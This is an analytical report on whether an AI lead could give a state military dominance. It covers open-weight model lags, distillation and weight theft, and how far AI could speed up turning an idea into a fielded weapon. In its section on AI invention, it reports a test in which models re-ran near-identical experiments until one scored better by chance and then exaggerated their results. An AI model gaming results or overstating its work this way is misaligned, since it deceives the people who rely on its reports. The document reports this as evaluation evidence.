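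Many developers already publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models. Several groups have measured how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a closed model had first reached each open model's score on a general index. Epoch AI averaged the gap on its own index of general ability, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured it on hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and separated the results of public tests from those of private ones.

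| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking tests, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests, 2026 (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests, 2026 (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

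The longest lag is on the private tests, whose questions developers can't see. This suggests that public scores overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because some developers train on similar questions. The true gap may be even larger because, as Raschka notes, companies can have stronger unreleased models.

The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

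### Distillation and theft

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, say that Chinese companies have kept up largely by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Their September 2026 report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies collected billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) through millions of requests, often using intermediaries to get around restrictions on Chinese users. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development.

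The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. This mistake is a reason for caution about the advisory's details, though it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

Independent evidence confirms that distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers, is common, but sources disagree about how much it has helped China narrow the gap with the United States. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for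 one of Alibaba's models. One American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, data and model design. Distillation is not inherently illegal, and Chinese officials defended it in July 2026 as a standard technique.

Distillation is better for following a leader than for overtaking one. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation requires access to the leader's model and can't reproduce all of its abilities. A state that wanted to keep a military lead could close its best model to the public. This would stop ordinary distillation, but the company that built the model would lose its customers.

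Theft of the weights would give a rival the whole model at once. The September advisory accuses the six companies of collecting outputs, not of stealing weights. The best-known loss of weights came in 2023, when somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online within about a week of its release to approved researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. None of these cases involved a state taking a leading company's best model, but that is only weak evidence that no state has done so, because both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep quiet.

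A rival that stole the leader's model would also have to build or buy the chips to run it, just as the Soviet Union needed equipment to use the bomb design it had copied. A rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model to do research. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly for this reason.

### What changes if research speeds up tenfold

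The Soviet Union needed four years to copy the atomic bomb. If AI made research ten times as fast, its effect on a similar lead would depend on which side had the AI and how much of the copying it could speed up.

| What speeds up | Time the rival needs to copy | Leader's research in that time, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 4 |
| Everything, on both sides | 5 months | 4 |
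| Research on both sides, but half the original four years was construction | 2.2 years | 22 |
| Everything, on the leader's side only | 4 years | 40 |

The third row is the most realistic of the faster cases. The rival finishes its research in about ten weeks, then spends two years building plants while the leader's AI keeps inventing. The leader would have to build its new weapons too, so many of the 22 years' worth of inventions would exist only as designs. Still, a rival that copied each weapon in turn might always be acquiring one that the leader had already surpassed.

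The lag between AI models would also matter more. If research moved at ten times the old pace, four months of it would equal 40 months at the old pace, slightly less than the length of the American nuclear monopoly. The lags of three to ten months measured in 2026 would equal two and a half to eight years. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War requires a lead equal to 20 or 30 years, so the present lags would be too short. They would be long enough if research sped up a hundredfold, or if the leader stopped releasing its best models and reporting its progress.

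The two sides might not know how large the lead was. In 1948, American planners could at least count their own bombs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. The leading country might act on an advantage it didn't have. It might also overlook a real one until a rival had caught up, as the United States might have done if it had planned around the CIA's estimate of 1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

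*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to develop AGI could dominate the others, and notes that if it could not, the losers might catch up in time. The record supports this doubt where the loser already has a secure second-strike capability. The United States led in stealth for 34 years, by far the longest lead in the first table, but still could not dictate to Russia or China.

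## How long AI would take to turn an idea into a fielded weapon

A lead in AI gives a state no military advantage until the state has turned the AI's ideas into equipment its forces can use. A weapon usually goes through five stages: someone has the idea, engineers design it, they test it and fix what fails, factories produce it in quantity, and the armed forces learn to use it. AI has already made some kinds of idea much faster to come up with. There is less evidence that it speeds up design and testing, and hardly any that it speeds up production and training.

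### Finding ideas

AI's most striking success so far is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents (programs that work on a task by themselves) found the proof in 88 hours. A second model took another 17 hours to put it into a form a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars.

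If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work. Researchers still steered them by giving different groups different versions of the problem, moving agents to Navier–Stokes after another group had solved a related question, and passing useful findings between groups. The researchers had also started because of rumours that somebody had solved two famous problems. A laboratory looking for an unknown way to detect submarines would have no such hint that a solution was within reach.

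AI is also very good at shorter calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The physicists found mistakes in several of their own solutions after first thinking the model's answers were wrong.

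However, physicists do calculations like these only late in a project, after choosing a good question and working out how to make it calculable. Chandra and colleagues say that today's agents have poor taste in questions and are bad at switching to a more promising one when they get stuck. They base this on experience and conversations, not measurements.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI carries out a whole research project. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks, and AI agents had up to ten hours to read the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. The original projects had taken about 270 days on average. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all the separate calculations, passed 23 per cent.

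Astra seldom failed because it didn't know the physics. In about half of its failed attempts, its reasoning was not rigorous enough. It sometimes checked an answer with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption. A weapons laboratory might not discover such a mistake until a prototype failed. But scores are rising quickly, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, passed only 7 per cent.

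AI has done even worse at inventing something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to devise a better way of training AI. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their results. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it.

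The test covered only one invention, so the results could easily differ for another. But AI research should suit an AI well, because its experiments run entirely on computers. An AI that can't yet invent a good training method by itself seems unlikely to invent a new kind of sensor unaided.

People working with AI have made faster progress. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges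 that outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The Los Alamos argument

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that AI helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check. They wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The later results fit their argument well. A computer can check a proof within hours, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research question is worth a year's work.

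The main example is code-breaking. Six mathematicians who each cost $20,000 a month might, at best, produce one promising new method a year, for about $1.4 million. AI could generate and test a thousand methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. If the thousand cost $300, each would cost 30 cents, and an AI method would be worth trying even if it were nearly five million times less likely to work than a human one.

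This advantage almost disappears when ideas are expensive to test. Suppose the laboratory wanted a new submarine detector, and each idea needed a $1 million trial at sea. An AI idea would then cost $1 million and a human one $2.4 million, so the AI's ideas would have to be at least about 40 per cent as likely to work as the human ones to be as good value. Generous and colleagues include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among the problems whose solutions are cheap to check. That is reasonable for software that navies can test on existing recordings, but not for a new sensor that they would have to build and take to sea.

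They also argue that defence planning depends on the pace of both weapons programmes and science, and that AI is speeding up only science. They calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s. An AI weather program reportedly ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until about 2045.

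The United States formally began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues fear that a deterrent this slow to modify could not keep up with an enemy who used AI to find ways to defeat it.

The time needed to build and deploy weapons would hold back the attacker too. A rival that discovered a new way to find American submarines would still have to build the sensors, place them across an ocean and supply weapons that could reach the submarines in time. An attacker could avoid most of this delay only if the attack needed nothing but software.

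In November 2025 the three knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They took little comfort from this, since another country would keep such a breakthrough secret. Their statement that they knew of none is more credible because they were asking for a large new computing facility for the national laboratories, and so had a reason to present the danger as urgent.

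### How much time faster design would save

AI can do some design work, but not yet reliably. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects such as computer-aided design, architecture and animation, the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their own research organisation, including graphic design and project planning. The best models earned 65 per cent of the available marks, but both tests are far easier than designing a missile.

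Even perfect design software would shorten a weapons programme only so far. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why. If one stage takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole programme becomes this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If design takes 30 per cent of a weapons programme's time and AI makes design ten times faster, the whole programme becomes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, times faster. Instant design would raise this only to 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, because the other 70 per cent would take as long as before.

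The table applies the law to an imaginary ten-year programme in which the idea takes six months, design, testing and production take three years each, and training takes six months.

| What AI speeds up | Length of programme | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 1 |
| Design, ten times faster | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| Design, instant | 7 years | 1.43 |
| Design, ten times faster; testing and production, twice as fast | 4.3 years | 2.3 |
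| Design, testing and production, all ten times faster | 1.9 years | 5.3 |
| All five stages, ten times faster | 1 year | 10 |

Once design is ten times faster, doubling the speed of testing and production saves another three years, as much as instant design would save by itself. If design, testing and production all became ten times faster, the idea and training stages would take up more than half of the remaining time.

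In real programmes, stages overlap. A better design may also fail fewer tests, so AI could shorten testing without making any single test faster. But some programmes would benefit even less than the example suggests. The 11 years for the Columbia-class submarine is the time needed to build the first boat, so faster design would mainly have let construction start earlier.

### Testing, production and training

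Simulations can replace some physical tests, but engineers need real results, and many of them, to know whether a simulation is right. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon works at least 95 per cent of the time, a state would need 59 successful tests in a row. The United States has tested its ground-based missile interceptors 20 times since 1999. At that rate, 59 tests would take about 80 years.

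Cheaper hardware would let a state test far more often. But a disarming strike on 300 weapons might need each attempt to have a 99.98 per cent chance of success, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 15,000 successful tests in a row. A state could gain some confidence by testing components separately, but those tests would not reveal faults in how the components worked together.

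In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that slow experiments would delay progress less if AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the most useful experiments, learn more from old data and run many trials at once. This is persuasive for problems such as engine design, where one good measurement can improve every later design, but less so for missile defence or submarine hunting, because no amount of planning can show which decoys a rival will use.

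Producing a weapon takes factories and workers as well as a design, and robots cannot yet replace most of those workers. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person".

Prices tend to fall as factories gain experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that solar panels have become more than 200 times cheaper per watt since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27 per cent each time capacity doubled. At that rate, total production of a weapon would have to grow about 150-fold to make it ten times cheaper. A country might manage this for drones, because it needs millions of them, but is unlikely to for submarines, which it builds a few at a time.

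No published trial shows that AI can greatly shorten the time an army needs to absorb a new weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if technology advanced ten times as fast while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Autonomous weapons would help by needing fewer trained operators, but commanders would still have to work out how to use them, and procurement officials would still have to approve contracts and budgets.

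Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays. An AI can devise an attack and test it on a simulated network, and copying the finished program takes seconds. But the last step, making sure the program works on a rival's real command system, is as hard as ever.

### Forecasts of AGI and faster research

The largest survey on the subject was conducted in 2023, before the results of 2026. Rendall and colleagues report that the 2,778 published AI researchers who responded gave, together, a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half also saw at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of that point. Rendall and colleagues say that estimates have since become much earlier, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade.

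MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the world's human research effort within two decades, and that if it does, a century of progress in the following ten years is more likely than not. They base this forecast on their own growth model and judgement, not a survey. They estimate that such progress would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

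That allowance assumes that extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. Where it can't, Amdahl's law limits the speedup. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires a programme to run ten times as fast, which is impossible if more than a tenth of its original time can't be shortened. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast is also an average across all fields, so it could come true even if weapons that need slow experiments lagged behind.

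Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, builds on METR's findings at Anthropic and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That condition is far from certain, since the low end of METR's range is 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration. Even if superintelligence did arrive in 2027, most of the weapons it designed would still have to be tested and produced.

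| Forecast | Who made it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance by 2047 that AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | 2,778 AI researchers | Survey, 2023 |
| Technology then advances more than ten times as fast within five years, with at least even odds | More than half of the same researchers | Same survey |
| A century of progress in the decade after AI matches human research effort, more likely than not | MacAskill and Moorhouse | Growth model and their own judgement, 2025 |
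| Superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds | Cotra | Extrapolation from METR's assessment, 2026 |

None of these forecasts covers the candidate technologies, and no published survey seems to have asked experts when AI would make any of them possible. The dates given for particular technologies come from individual writers and small teams. Few AI researchers know how long it takes to test an interceptor or build a submarine, so a survey would be more useful if it asked sonar engineers, missile testers and shipbuilders how long each stage of their work would take with unlimited help from AI.
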